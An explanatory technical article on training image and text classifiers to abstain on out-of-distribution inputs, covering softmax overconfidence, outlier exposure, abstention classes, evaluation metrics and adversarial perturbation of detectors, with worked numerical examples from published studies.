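# Training neural networks to abstain on out-of-distribution inputs

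## What does it mean for a classifier to abstain, and why does it have to be taught?

A neural network that classifies handwritten digits has ten possible answers, 0 to 9. If it is given a photograph of a shoe, it still returns one of the ten, because its output layer has no other options. The user sees a "7", often with a high probability, and no sign that the input isn't a digit. A classifier that can abstain has one more possible response, "no answer", written ⊥. Researchers try to train networks to return ⊥ for the shoe and still classify digits about as well as before.

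Abstention predates modern neural networks. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces it to work by Chow and by Hellman in 1970. It matters most where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, as in medical diagnosis, where a human expert can take the cases on which the classifier abstains.

Ordinary classifiers rely on the assumption that the classes in the training data are all the classes there are. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) calls this the closed-set assumption in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. An input from the same distribution as the training data is valid, or in-distribution (ID), and an input from any other distribution is out-of-distribution (OOD). The shoe is OOD and also invalid in a stronger sense, because none of the ten labels would be correct for it.

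Showing a shoe to a digit classifier is a standard laboratory test. MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes Fashion-MNIST as a collection of the same number of product photographs from the online shop Zalando, including sandals, sneakers and ankle boots, in the same 28×28 format. A digit network can therefore process the clothing images unchanged, and researchers can count how often it treats them as digits.

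### Why softmax has no room for "none of these"

For each input x, a classifier with K labels computes K real numbers, the logits, one per label. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of label k, and the sum runs over all K labels. The classifier returns the label with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p for the correct label, averaged over the training data. Every term of this loss comes from an input with a known label, so the loss doesn't depend on what the network outputs for shoes.

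Take a small network with only three labels, 1, 4 and 7. A cleanly written 7 produces the logits 0, 1 and 4. Their exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 54.60, which add up to 58.32, so the probabilities are 0.017, 0.047 and 0.936. Now suppose a shoe produces −9, −8 and −5. All three logits are strongly negative, and one might like to read that as evidence against every label. Softmax returns 0.017, 0.047 and 0.936 again, because the formula depends only on the differences between logits. The least confident output it can give is one third for each digit, and even then the whole probability lies on digits. (The overall size of the logits does carry information. Valdenegro-Toro describes an "energy" score that uses the very sum softmax divides by.)

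In practice, classifiers also rarely spread probability evenly across the classes. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attribute this to the exponential in the softmax, because a small increase in one logit can shift a lot of probability. When they fed random Gaussian noise to a digit classifier, its average confidence was 91%.

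### Three ways to return no answer

Formally, an abstaining classifier is a predictor h together with a rule for withholding its output:

m(x) = h(x) if s(x) ≥ τ, and m(x) = ⊥ otherwise

The score s(x) should be high for inputs the classifier ought to answer, and τ is a threshold. Methods differ in how they obtain the score.

The easiest way to decide when to abstain is to set a threshold on the network's own confidence, which requires no retraining. Chow worked out where to set the threshold when the penalties for an error and for an abstention are known. But the rule works poorly if the confidence scores are unreliable.

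An abstention class builds the decision to abstain into the network. A classifier with K classes gets one extra output, and it abstains when that output is the largest. Hendrickx and colleagues note that prediction and abstention then share one training process and can improve each other. However, the network has to be retrained, and the training needs examples on which it should abstain.

A separate rejection function filters inputs before they reach the classifier. It can be a model fitted to the training inputs that passes on only the inputs that resemble them. It works with any classifier and makes the reason for an abstention easy to trace. But because it shares no information with the classifier, it cannot learn where the classifier tends to go wrong. Hendrickx and colleagues observe that designers typically use it only to reject unfamiliar inputs.

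### Four kinds of input

A clean 7 is a valid input, and the classifier should label it. A scrawl halfway between a 4 and a 9 comes from the right distribution but is ambiguous, because both labels are plausible and more training data would not show which is correct. The shoe is OOD. An adversarially perturbed 7 is one whose pixels an attacker has changed slightly so that the network outputs 2, though a person still reads 7. Researchers disagree about whether the classifier should output "7" or ⊥ for the perturbed image, since either would avoid the error.

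The difference between ambiguous and OOD inputs matters because a classifier's confidence doesn't reliably separate them. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) measured the entropy of the softmax output on clean digits, artificial in-between digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing. Entropy is high when the probability is spread out across classes. It was reliably higher for the in-between digits than for the clean ones, but for the clothing it was arbitrary. The same clothing image could get a low, middling or high value from different networks trained on the same data. A threshold on entropy would therefore reject many in-between digits and accept an unpredictable share of the clothing.

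In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022), softmax-based scores separated ambiguous inputs from clean ones well. Scores that compare a network's internal activations with those from training did poorly on ambiguous inputs but well on OOD ones. Results for adversarial inputs fell in between and depended on the attack. A perturbation just strong enough to flip the label leaves the confidence low, so a threshold catches it easily, but a stronger attack may leave the confidence high.

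An OOD input can also have a known label, and this case drew the attention of researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their operators intend. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) lists "inductive ambiguity identification" among eight research topics. The problem is how to build systems that detect when the training data leave a classification undetermined, and then ask the user. The paper retells, as a parable, the story of a US army network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so the network learned to sort by brightness. A Soviet tank on a cloudy day has a correct label, but the training set doesn't determine whether to classify the image by tank or by brightness. Taylor and colleagues want a classifier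 that asks about such an image, because they expect future systems to learn human preferences from examples in much the same way. A method that is right 95% of the time does not meet their standard, since a single error might be too many.

A minimax calculation gives "too far from the training data" an exact meaning. Suppose tests show that relying on the classifier costs at most 1 on average over the training distribution, and nobody can tell how that cost is spread over individual inputs. An input that is rare in training could then hide a very large cost, up to 1/p_train(x). If the system uses the classifier on input x with probability π(x), the worst expected cost at test time is the largest value of π(x)·p_test(x)/p_train(x). To keep it below a limit d while abstaining as little as possible, set

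π(x) = min(1, d·p_train(x)/p_test(x))

With d = 2, the classifier answers one time in five on an input that is ten times as common at test time as in training. It always abstains on an input that could never have appeared in training. The rule is simple but hard to use on images because it requires the probability distributions of both training and test inputs, and neither is known for photographs.

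### Two numbers for one score

Researchers mostly use two metrics to compare abstention scores. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random valid input scores higher than a random OOD input, as Hendrycks and Gimpel explain. Guessing gives 50%. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs the classifier accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of valid inputs. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) was an early paper to use FPR95.

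Ten inputs are enough to work through both:

| Input | Confidence scores |
|---|---|
| Five digits (valid) | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 |
| Five shoes (OOD) | 0.93, 0.70, 0.55, 0.45, 0.40 |

The five digits and five shoes form 25 pairs of one digit and one shoe. The top three digits score higher than all five shoes, the digit at 0.90 scores higher than four, and the digit at 0.60 scores higher than three. The digit therefore scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 88%. For FPR95, accepting 95% of five digits means accepting all five, so the threshold has to drop to 0.60. The shoes at 0.93 and 0.70 are then also accepted, so FPR95 is 40%.

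If the worst digit scored 0.72 instead of 0.60, AUROC would rise only to 92%, but FPR95 would halve to 20%. This is because FPR95 depends on the few valid inputs with the lowest scores, whereas AUROC averages over all the inputs. Both metrics also depend heavily on which OOD inputs the tester chooses.

### How far plain confidence gets

A network without any training in abstention can still detect many out-of-distribution inputs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, trained an ordinary digit classifier and measured an average confidence of 0.991 on digits and 0.654 on Fashion-MNIST. Thresholding that confidence gave an AUROC of 97.2% and an FPR95 of 12.1%, meaning that a threshold that accepted 95% of digits also accepted 12.1% of clothing images. Valdenegro-Toro reports nearly the same AUROC,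 0.97, for a network that averages over several randomly thinned copies of itself, though it still gave some clothing images very low uncertainty and some digits high uncertainty.

When Hein and colleagues replaced the clothing images with handwritten letters, which are harder to tell from digits, the digit network's FPR95 rose to 37.4%. Their classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, had an FPR95 of 78.3% on photographs of house numbers. Confidence therefore ranks valid inputs above OOD ones more often than not, but this ranking is a by-product of training for a different task, and it can be weak even when the two kinds of input seem easy to tell apart.

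### Why confidence grows far from the training data

Hein and colleagues also proved that a large class of networks can become arbitrarily confident on inputs far from the training data. The theorem covers networks whose units apply the ReLU function, max(0, t), which passes positive values through and sets negative ones to zero. Such a network is piecewise affine, meaning that it divides the input space into finitely many convex regions with flat sides, and on each region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant, f(x) = Vx + a.

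The theorem requires that no two rows of V be identical on any region, so no two labels may respond to the input in exactly the same way. The authors consider this condition very weak for a normally trained network. If it holds, then for almost every input x and every ε > 0, there is a scaling factor α at which some label has a probability of at least 1 − ε on the input αx. As α grows, this probability tends to 1.

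The proof follows the points αx along the ray from the origin through x as α grows. The ray can enter each convex region only once, because a convex set contains the whole segment between any two of its points. There are finitely many regions, so the ray eventually stays in one. In that region, the logit of label k is α⟨vₖ, x⟩ + aₖ, where vₖ is the k-th row of V, so it is linear in α with slope ⟨vₖ, x⟩. For almost every x, one logit has the largest slope. Its lead over every other logit then grows linearly with α, so the softmax probability of its label approaches 1.

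If the three logits along the ray are 0.5α, 0.3α and 0, for example, the confidence is 0.41 at α = 1, 0.88 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 50. The confidence rises even though the input has only moved further from everything in the training set and provides no new evidence for the label.

Some simple fixes are therefore not enough. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant, makes the lines less steep, but they still diverge, so the network's confidence eventually exceeds any threshold below 1. The theorem also applies to a network with an abstention class, since that class only adds one more line. If that line is the steepest, the network abstains with near-certainty, as desired, but only training can make it the steepest.

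Softmax alone does not cause high confidence far from the training data. Hein and colleagues show that in radial basis function networks, which also use softmax, every label's probability approaches 1/K far from all the training points. This happens because the logits are sums of bumps centred on training points, and the bumps fade with distance.

The theorem concerns inputs that move out along a ray forever, so the paper acknowledges that it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. The paper also tests the construction on random noise, looking for the smallest scaling factor at which an ordinary network reaches 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for the digit network and 8.1 for the CIFAR-10 network. When the scaled noise was forced back into the valid pixel range, at least 98.7% of the images still received more than 95% confidence on each of the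 four datasets.

Networks are more likely to reach their limiting behaviour on inputs without a natural bound. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) uses time as an input, and its experiments on synthetic and real data reached this behaviour only a few years beyond the observed time points.

The theorem does not cover networks with smooth units such as GELU, a rounded relative of ReLU, and Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) warn in *Exactness at Inference* against extending it by intuition. The GELU network they measured diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit grows linearly on one side and flattens to zero on the other, which suggests that a whole network would too. The digit classifier that gave 91% confidence on Gaussian noise was also a GELU network, so overconfidence on out-of-distribution inputs also occurs in networks the theorem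 does not cover.

Hein and colleagues conclude that adjusting the softmax output after training cannot be enough. They see two alternatives, either adding a second model that describes valid or OOD inputs or changing the training to enforce low confidence away from the training data. They chose to change the training. Outlier exposure also changes the training, by teaching the network to give a near-uniform output on stand-ins for OOD inputs.

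### Adversarial perturbation and adversarial training

A network trained on sample OOD inputs may still give high confidence to inputs close to those samples. The method for preventing this comes from work on adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input chosen to make the classifier fail. "Small" usually means that no pixel changes by more than a fixed amount ε.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote attack and defence as one problem:

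min over θ of E[ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, L is the loss, y is the correct label and δ is the perturbation, which can change each pixel by at most ε. The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the allowed perturbation that increases the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, a search for weights that keep the loss low even after the attack.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the inner maximum. It starts from a random point within the allowed range around x and repeats

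x′ ← Π( x′ + η·sign(∇L(θ, x′, y)) )

The gradient ∇L gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss. Each pixel moves by a small step η in that direction, and the projection Π brings any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back within that limit. Adversarial training applies several such steps to each batch of inputs, then updates the weights on the perturbed inputs instead of the originals.

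PGD is a search, so it can miss the worst case. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based methods will not do much better, but conceded that isolated points with far higher loss might exist. PGD is therefore a hard test, but withstanding it does not prove that a network is safe.

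Their CIFAR-10 network classified 46% of attacked images correctly in 2017. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reports that the most robust model on the public leaderboard classifies 75.28% correctly under a standard suite of four attacks that change each pixel by at most 8/255. Robustness still lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. That model classifies 93.6% of them correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best model without adversarial training.

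For abstention, the abstention score replaces the loss in the inner maximum. An attacker can raise the score of a shoe image until the classifier accepts it (an OOD→ID attack), or lower the score of a genuine 7 until the classifier abstains (an ID→OOD attack). A trainer can run the same searches first and train the network on the inputs they find. The search can also change the network's weights instead of the input, looking for a nearby network that accepts the shoe.

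## What should a network be trained to output on an invalid input?

Training a digit classifier to abstain on a shoe image requires choosing what it should output for that image, because cross-entropy needs a target for every training input. This choice has to come before any search for the shoe image that the classifier most readily accepts. The target for a 7 puts all the probability on label 7, but no label is correct for a shoe. Most methods either spread the target probability evenly over the known labels or add a "no answer" output and put all the probability there.

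### Equal probability for every label

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, chose the even spread. Their training minimises

E_valid[ −log p_y(x) ] + λ·E_outlier[ −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x′) ]

The first term is the ordinary classification loss on valid inputs. The second is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the network's output on a training outlier x′. Its minimum is log K, reached when every label gets probability 1/K. The authors set the weight λ to 0.5 for images and 1 for text so that accuracy on valid inputs hardly changed. At test time the classifier still abstains when its largest probability falls below a threshold, so only the training differs from the plain confidence method.

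For most of the image experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues took trained classifiers and trained them for ten more epochs with outliers. The outliers for the CIFAR networks came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of pictures scraped from the web. They then tested the networks on kinds of OOD input that were not used in training. They reversed the definition of FPR95 given above, measuring the share of valid inputs the classifier rejects when its threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. This false-alarm rate fell from 34.9% to 9.5% for CIFAR-10, and AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8%. For CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes, the false-alarm rate fell from 62.7% to 38.5%. A house-number classifier became better at rejecting icons such as emojis, although its training outliers were ordinary photographs.

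Training on outliers can also help when the score is something other than softmax confidence. Hendrycks and colleagues tried a "confidence branch", a separate output between 0 and 1 that estimates how far to trust the classifier. Training it towards 0 on outliers cut its false-alarm rate for CIFAR-10 from 38.7% to 20.8%.

### An extra output for "no answer"

Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021), in *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*, labelled every training outlier K+1 and trained with ordinary cross-entropy:

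E_valid[ −log p_y(x) ] + E_outlier[ −log p_⊥(x′) ]

Here p_⊥ is the probability of the added class. The network, called a deep abstaining classifier, abstains when p_⊥ exceeds a threshold, which need not be the point where ⊥ becomes the most probable output. ATOM also uses an abstention class, and it perturbs its training outliers adversarially.

The two losses push the network in different directions. Suppose a shoe produces the logits 0, 1 and 4 for the labels 1, 4 and 7, the same ones as the clean 7 in the earlier example. The probabilities are again 0.017, 0.047 and 0.936. The outlier-exposure loss is the average of −log p over the three labels:

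(4.066 + 3.066 + 0.066) / 3 = 2.40

Its minimum is log 3, or 1.10. If the network also has a fourth output with logit 0, the exponentials add up to 59.32 and p_⊥ is 0.017. The abstention-class loss is then −log p_⊥ = 4.08, and its minimum is 0.

For both losses, the gradient with respect to a logit is the output probability minus the target probability:

| Output | Gradient, outlier exposure | Gradient, abstention class |
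|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.017 − 0.333 = −0.316 | 0.017 − 0 = +0.017 |
| 4 | 0.047 − 0.333 = −0.287 | 0.046 − 0 = +0.046 |
| 7 | 0.936 − 0.333 = +0.603 | 0.920 − 0 = +0.920 |
| ⊥ | none | 0.017 − 1 = −0.983 |

Training moves each logit in the direction opposite its gradient. Outlier exposure lowers the logit for 7 and raises the logits for 1 and 4 until all three are equal. Training with an abstention class, ⊥, lowers all three label logits, with the largest decrease for 7, and raises the logit for ⊥.

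Outlier exposure trains a network to score 7 and 1 equally on this shoe, while a network trained with an abstention class can still score 7 higher. If the ⊥ logit rises to 10 and the other logits don't change, p_⊥ is 99.7%, and 7 is still far more probable than any other digit.

The extra output also gives the network a fixed point of comparison. With only three labels, the logits −9, −8 and −5 gave the same softmax output as 0, 1 and 4. Adding a ⊥ logit of 0 to the first set makes p_⊥ 99.3%, so the network now abstains when all the label scores are low.

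### Did the extra output help?

Hendrycks and colleagues had tried a reject class and found it less competitive than their uniform target. Thulasidasan and colleagues got the opposite result with 100,000 unlabelled pictures from Tiny Images as training outliers. Some of their false-alarm rates, in per cent:

| Valid inputs | OOD inputs | Outlier exposure | Abstention class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes (Places365) | 17.3 | 0.2 |
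| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes (Places365) | 49.8 | 23.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 42.9 | 40.5 |
| Film reviews (SST) | Restaurant reviews | 11.3 | 0.1 |
| Film reviews (SST) | Descriptions of images | 33.0 | 70.9 |

The abstention class did better in most comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin, but did worse in several of the text comparisons. The 40.5% for house numbers is effectively a tie, because it varied by about 12 points between training runs. For images, the outlier-exposure figures came from earlier publications rather than from training both kinds of network side by side, so differences in the training recipe could account for part of the gap.

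Thulasidasan and colleagues say that having no λ to tune is a practical advantage. But someone still has to choose how many outliers to mix in with the valid inputs, and that number has much the same effect as λ.

### One abstention class or many?

Critics of the abstention class argue that it forces very different inputs into one region of the network's internal representation. The last layer of a network scores each class by a weighted sum of features, so the abstention class has only one set of weights to pick out noise, shoes and street scenes. Thulasidasan and colleagues acknowledge this concern and respond with their test results.

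Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) addressed the objection in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* by using 68 abstention classes. Their classifier diagnoses 26 common skin conditions from one to six photographs per case. The dataset also held 199 rarer conditions, each with fewer than 100 cases and some with only one. The team used 68 of these as training outliers, 66 for choosing settings and 65 for the test, so the test contained no rare condition from training. The training set had 8,854 cases of common conditions and 1,111 of rare ones.

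Each of the 68 conditions got its own output. The loss has a fine part and a coarse part:

L = −log p_c(x) + λ·(−log P_group(x))

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy over all 94 conditions, where c is the correct one. In the second term, P_group is the total probability of c's group, either the 26 common conditions or the 68 rare ones. At test time, the classifier abstains when the rare group's total probability is high, regardless of how it is split among the 68 conditions.

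For a rare case, the coarse term raises the logits of all 68 rare conditions, each in proportion to its current probability. An unseen condition may resemble several of them only slightly. The network could then assign a low probability to each of many abstention classes, and these could still add up to a high total.

The authors trained five networks per method from the same pre-trained model:

| Training target for rare conditions | AUROC (%) | Accuracy on common conditions (%) |
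|---|---|---|
| None (softmax confidence only) | 72.1 | 69.1 |
| Uniform output (outlier exposure) | 72.9 | 68.2 |
| One abstention class | 75.6 | 72.8 |
| 68 abstention classes, λ = 0 | 78.3 | 75.6 |
| 68 abstention classes, λ = 0.1 | 79.4 | 74.0 |
| 68 abstention classes, λ = 1 | 71.3 | 50.5 |

Most of the improvement came from splitting the abstention class. The coarse term added about one point of AUROC, roughly the variation between runs, and a large λ seriously hurt performance. One likely reason is that when the input shows a common condition, the coarse term raises the logits of all 26 common conditions, which doesn't help the network tell them apart.

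The comparison isn't quite even, because the 68-class networks also received the diagnoses of the rare cases. A hospital may well have such labels, but pictures scraped from the web usually lack them. Even the best of these networks ranked a common case above an unseen rare one only about four times in five, which shows how much harder it is to recognise an unfamiliar rash among other rashes than a picture of a shoe among pictures of digits.

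### Learning to abstain from valid inputs alone

*Deep Gamblers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) also adds an output to the classifier but needs no outliers. It treats classification as a bet. The network divides one unit of money among the K labels and a reserve, which is the abstention output. Money on the correct label comes back multiplied by a payoff o, the reserve comes back unchanged, and the rest is lost. Training minimises

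−log( o·p_y(x) + p_⊥(x) )

Without the reserve, this would be ordinary cross-entropy plus a constant.

A short calculation shows what the reserve measures. Let q be the chance that the network's best label is correct, and suppose it bets b on that label and keeps 1 − b. The expected logarithm of its money is

q·log(1 + (o − 1)b) + (1 − q)·log(1 − b)

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives b = (qo − 1)/(o − 1), so the ideal reserve is

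p_⊥ = o(1 − q)/(o − 1)

as long as q is at least 1/o. Below that, the network should keep everything. With a payoff of 1.5, it should reserve 30% when its best label is right nine times in ten, 60% when it is right eight times in ten, and everything when it is right less than two times in three. A lower payoff makes it more cautious.

The network therefore learns an abstention output that measures how doubtful the label is. A scrawl that could be a 4 or a 9 should get a high value. The loss doesn't determine the value for an image of a shoe, so the network will reject shoes only if it happens to generalise that way.

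It can still be a useful way to train. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros Olivares and Brockmeier, November 2025) compared *Deep Gamblers* with the confidence branch and with ConfidNet, which trains an auxiliary model to predict the classifier's confidence. For each of four sets of valid images, the paper tested the methods on that set's own test images and on eight OOD sets, making 36 comparisons. Its measure, AUGRC, is the chance that a prediction is both wrong and accepted, averaged over all thresholds.

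*Deep Gamblers* training gave the best result in 22 of the 36 comparisons when the network made a single pass over each image. With 50 passes and random units switched off (Monte Carlo dropout), it was best in only 8, and ConfidNet was best in 24. These figures are weak evidence about the abstention output itself, because each comparison used the best of many scores tried on the trained networks, such as softmax confidence and distances between internal features. After training with betting, some score could often detect errors and OOD inputs well.

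### What an ideal abstention class learns

When the training set does contain outliers, it is possible to work out exactly what the abstention class should output. Write p_valid(x) and p_out(x) for the densities of valid inputs and training outliers, and let the training mix contain λ outliers for every valid input. The chance that an input found at x is an outlier is then

a(x) = λ·p_out(x) / ( p_valid(x) + λ·p_out(x) )

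Suppose the network gives ⊥ the probability q at x and divides the remaining 1 − q among the labels in shares cₖ. Its expected loss at x is

−a·log q − (1 − a)·log(1 − q) − (1 − a)·Σₖ P(k | x, valid)·log cₖ

The last term involves only the label shares, so q can be chosen separately. The derivative with respect to q is −a/q + (1 − a)/(1 − q), which is zero at q = a. The ideal abstention output is therefore the probability that x is an outlier. With r = p_out(x)/p_valid(x), it becomes

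p_⊥(x) = λr / (1 + λr)

The ideal output depends on x only through the density ratio r. An image whose density is four times as high among the outliers as among the digits gets 0.8 if training uses equal numbers of each, and 0.31 if it uses one outlier for every nine digits. The mix doesn't change the ranking of inputs, because λr/(1 + λr) increases with r for any ratio λ of outliers to digits. The ideal AUROC and FPR95 therefore stay the same, but a fixed cut-off such as 0.5 rejects more inputs when training includes a larger share of outliers.

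If the training outliers are a fair sample of the inputs the system will receive, an ideal abstention class also gives an estimate of p_train(x)/p_test(x), the ratio used in the minimax rule. With an even mix and p_⊥ = 0.8, the ratio is 0.25, and the rule with d = 2 would use the classifier half the time. However, the assumption about the outliers is strong. A valid input that has changed in appearance, such as a blurred 7, can also land where r is high and be rejected.

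### Why different targets give similar results

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derived this ideal output and did the same for other methods. Outlier exposure has two targets at each x, the true label probabilities and the uniform distribution, and the ideal output is their weighted average:

pₖ(x) = (1 − a)·P(k | x, valid) + a/K

This contains the same outlier probability a as before. Another method trains the energy score to be low on valid inputs and high on outliers, and in the ideal case it ranks inputs exactly as 1 − a does. So all these methods estimate a, and some combine it with the classifier's confidence in the label.

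Three made-up inputs to a ten-digit classifier show the effect of the mixing:

| Input | 1 − a | Best label, if valid | Score: 1 − p_⊥ | Score: largest label probability, abstention class | Score: largest probability, outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean 7 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Scrawl, 4 or 9 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Odd shape like a 7 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

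The score 1 − p_⊥ ranks the scrawl above the odd shape, which is right if the aim is only to find OOD inputs. The other two scores reverse the order because they are also lower when the label is uncertain. If the test outliers came from the same distribution as the training outliers, 1 − p_⊥ would be the best possible score. When the distributions differ, the label probabilities can add useful information.

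This may explain why outlier exposure helped so little in dermatology. The classifier was right on only about 70% of common cases, which left many valid inputs with a doubtful label and therefore a low score.

Bitterwolf and colleagues then trained the methods with the same network design, schedule and training outliers. Over five combinations of datasets, the average FPR95 (here the share of OOD inputs accepted) was 60.8% for an ordinary classifier, 19.5% for outlier exposure and 19.3% for the abstention class. A classifier trained jointly with a separate "valid or outlier" output reached 18.4%. Using the outliers greatly reduced FPR95, on average by about the same amount whichever target was used. The conflicting verdicts on the abstention class in 2018 and 2021 probably came more from training details than from the target.

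The averages hide large differences between test sets. The networks trained on CIFAR-10 used photographs from OpenImages as outliers. The abstention output accepted 2.4% of house-number images, compared with 9.6% for outlier exposure. But it accepted 72.0% of CIFAR-100 photographs, which show similar subjects in the same format, compared with 54.1% for outlier exposure. An ordinary classifier with no outlier training accepted 60.4% of them, so the abstention output did worse than plain confidence. The density ratio suggests that this is because a CIFAR-100 photograph may look more like a CIFAR-10 photograph than like one from OpenImages, whatever it depicts. Scoring the abstention network by its largest label probability instead lowered its acceptance rate to 55.2%. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend that score as the safest choice when nobody knows what the test inputs will be.

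They also found that it helps to learn both tasks in one network. A separate network trained only to tell CIFAR-10 from outliers had an average FPR95 of 23.5%, which fell to 19.6% when it shared its internal layers with the label classifier. The label classifier's confidence also detected OOD inputs better than an ordinary network's, with an FPR95 of 29.3% against 53.0%, even though the classifier's own loss was computed without outliers.

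### Regions that neither set covers

The formula for a(x) is undefined where both densities are zero, because it becomes 0/0. No training input falls there, so the network's output there doesn't affect the loss. That output depends on how the network extrapolates from its training data, and the theorem on ReLU networks shows that it may do so with growing confidence.

Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore suggest outliers whose distribution covers the whole input space. Uniform noise does this, but it is a poor choice. Its density is constant, so r depends only on p_valid, and the ideal network ranks inputs by their density among valid inputs. A network can also learn to tell photographs from noise without learning anything useful about other photographs. Models that estimate p_valid directly are meant to produce the same ranking, and they can fail badly. One that Hendrycks and colleagues trained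 on CIFAR-10 assigned a higher density to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs. Its AUROC was 15.8%, far worse than guessing, and training with outliers raised it to 75.8%.

Roos (2020), in *Utilizing a Null Class to Restrict Decision Spaces*, tested how much of the input space a network stops assigning to real classes when it is trained on different kinds of outliers. He began with three-pixel images, which can be drawn as points in a cube. A network trained on two simple patterns divided the whole cube between them. When he replaced half of the training images with uniform noise labelled "null", the region assigned to each pattern shrank to fit closely around its examples.

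MNIST images have 784 pixels and more than 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible values, so random noise can sample only a vanishing fraction of them. Roos used three kinds of null image:

- uniform noise, with every pixel drawn at random;
- mixed digits, each the average of two images of different digits;
- shuffled digits, in which he cut a digit into square tiles and rearranged them.

He trained networks on every combination of the three, with nulls making up half of the training images, and repeated the experiment 30 times. Each time, he also trained a baseline network without nulls and used it to make 1,000 adversarial images. He made them with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of size ε, whereas PGD takes many small ones. For each image, he looked for the smallest ε that made the baseline return a wrong digit.

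The best networks classified nearly all of these images as null and very rarely as a wrong digit. Accuracy on unperturbed digits stayed at about 99%, slightly below the baseline. Protection depended heavily on the kind of null used in training. Noise alone gave little more protection than no nulls. Mixed digits protected networks up to an ε of about 0.6, and shuffled digits did so at about 0.5 and above, where the images no longer look like digits. Networks trained on both were protected over the whole range from 0 to 1.

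Roos attributes this to where the nulls lie. MNIST pixels are almost all black or white, so the digits sit near the corners of the input space. A small perturbation moves an image away from its corner towards another, and the mixed digits lie between those corners. Uniform noise almost never lands there, so it leaves the space between the digits uncovered.

The drawback of this protection was that the best networks returned null for nearly every image perturbed by more than 0.1, including many in which a person can easily read the digit.

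The attack was also weak. Roos computed every perturbation on the baseline network and then tested the null-trained networks on the results, so no attack used the null-trained networks' own gradients to look for gaps between the nulls. He says that tests on photographs and with stronger attacks, such as projected gradient descent, still need to be done.

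## What changes when the training inputs are adversarially perturbed?

Outlier exposure works well as long as nobody tampers with the inputs. In *HALO*, Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outlier exposure and tested it on photographs of house numbers. Its AUROC was 99.68%, so a CIFAR-10 photograph almost always scored as more valid than a house number. They then changed every pixel of the test images by up to 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, to make the abstention score wrong. With both sets of images perturbed, the AUROC fell to 0.00%, which means that practically every house number scored as more valid than every CIFAR-10 photograph.

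Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, tested even smaller changes, of at most 1/255, which is one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. These changes raised the FPR95 of outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 from 4.47% to 99.99%, averaged over six OOD test sets.

A simple model shows how such small changes can matter. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Suppose the log-odds of abstaining, log(p_⊥/(1 − p_⊥)), are a weighted sum of these numbers, and the weights have an average absolute value of 0.05. If an attacker moves every number by 8/255 in the direction that lowers the sum, the small changes add up to a drop of 3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255 = 4.8. For an image of a house number with p_⊥ = 0.99, the log-odds fall from 4.6 to −0.2, which lowers p_⊥ to 0.44.

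### Two directions of attack

An OOD→ID attacker tries to perturb an out-of-distribution input so that a network trained with outlier exposure concentrates its output on one label and answers instead of abstaining. An ID→OOD attacker tries to make the network abstain on an in-distribution input by flattening the output towards equal probabilities.

The two attacks do different kinds of harm. Lyons Keenan and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that slows down when its camera input looks unfamiliar. An OOD→ID attack could make dense fog look like a normal road, so the car would keep its speed. An ID→OOD attack could make the car slow down on a clear road.

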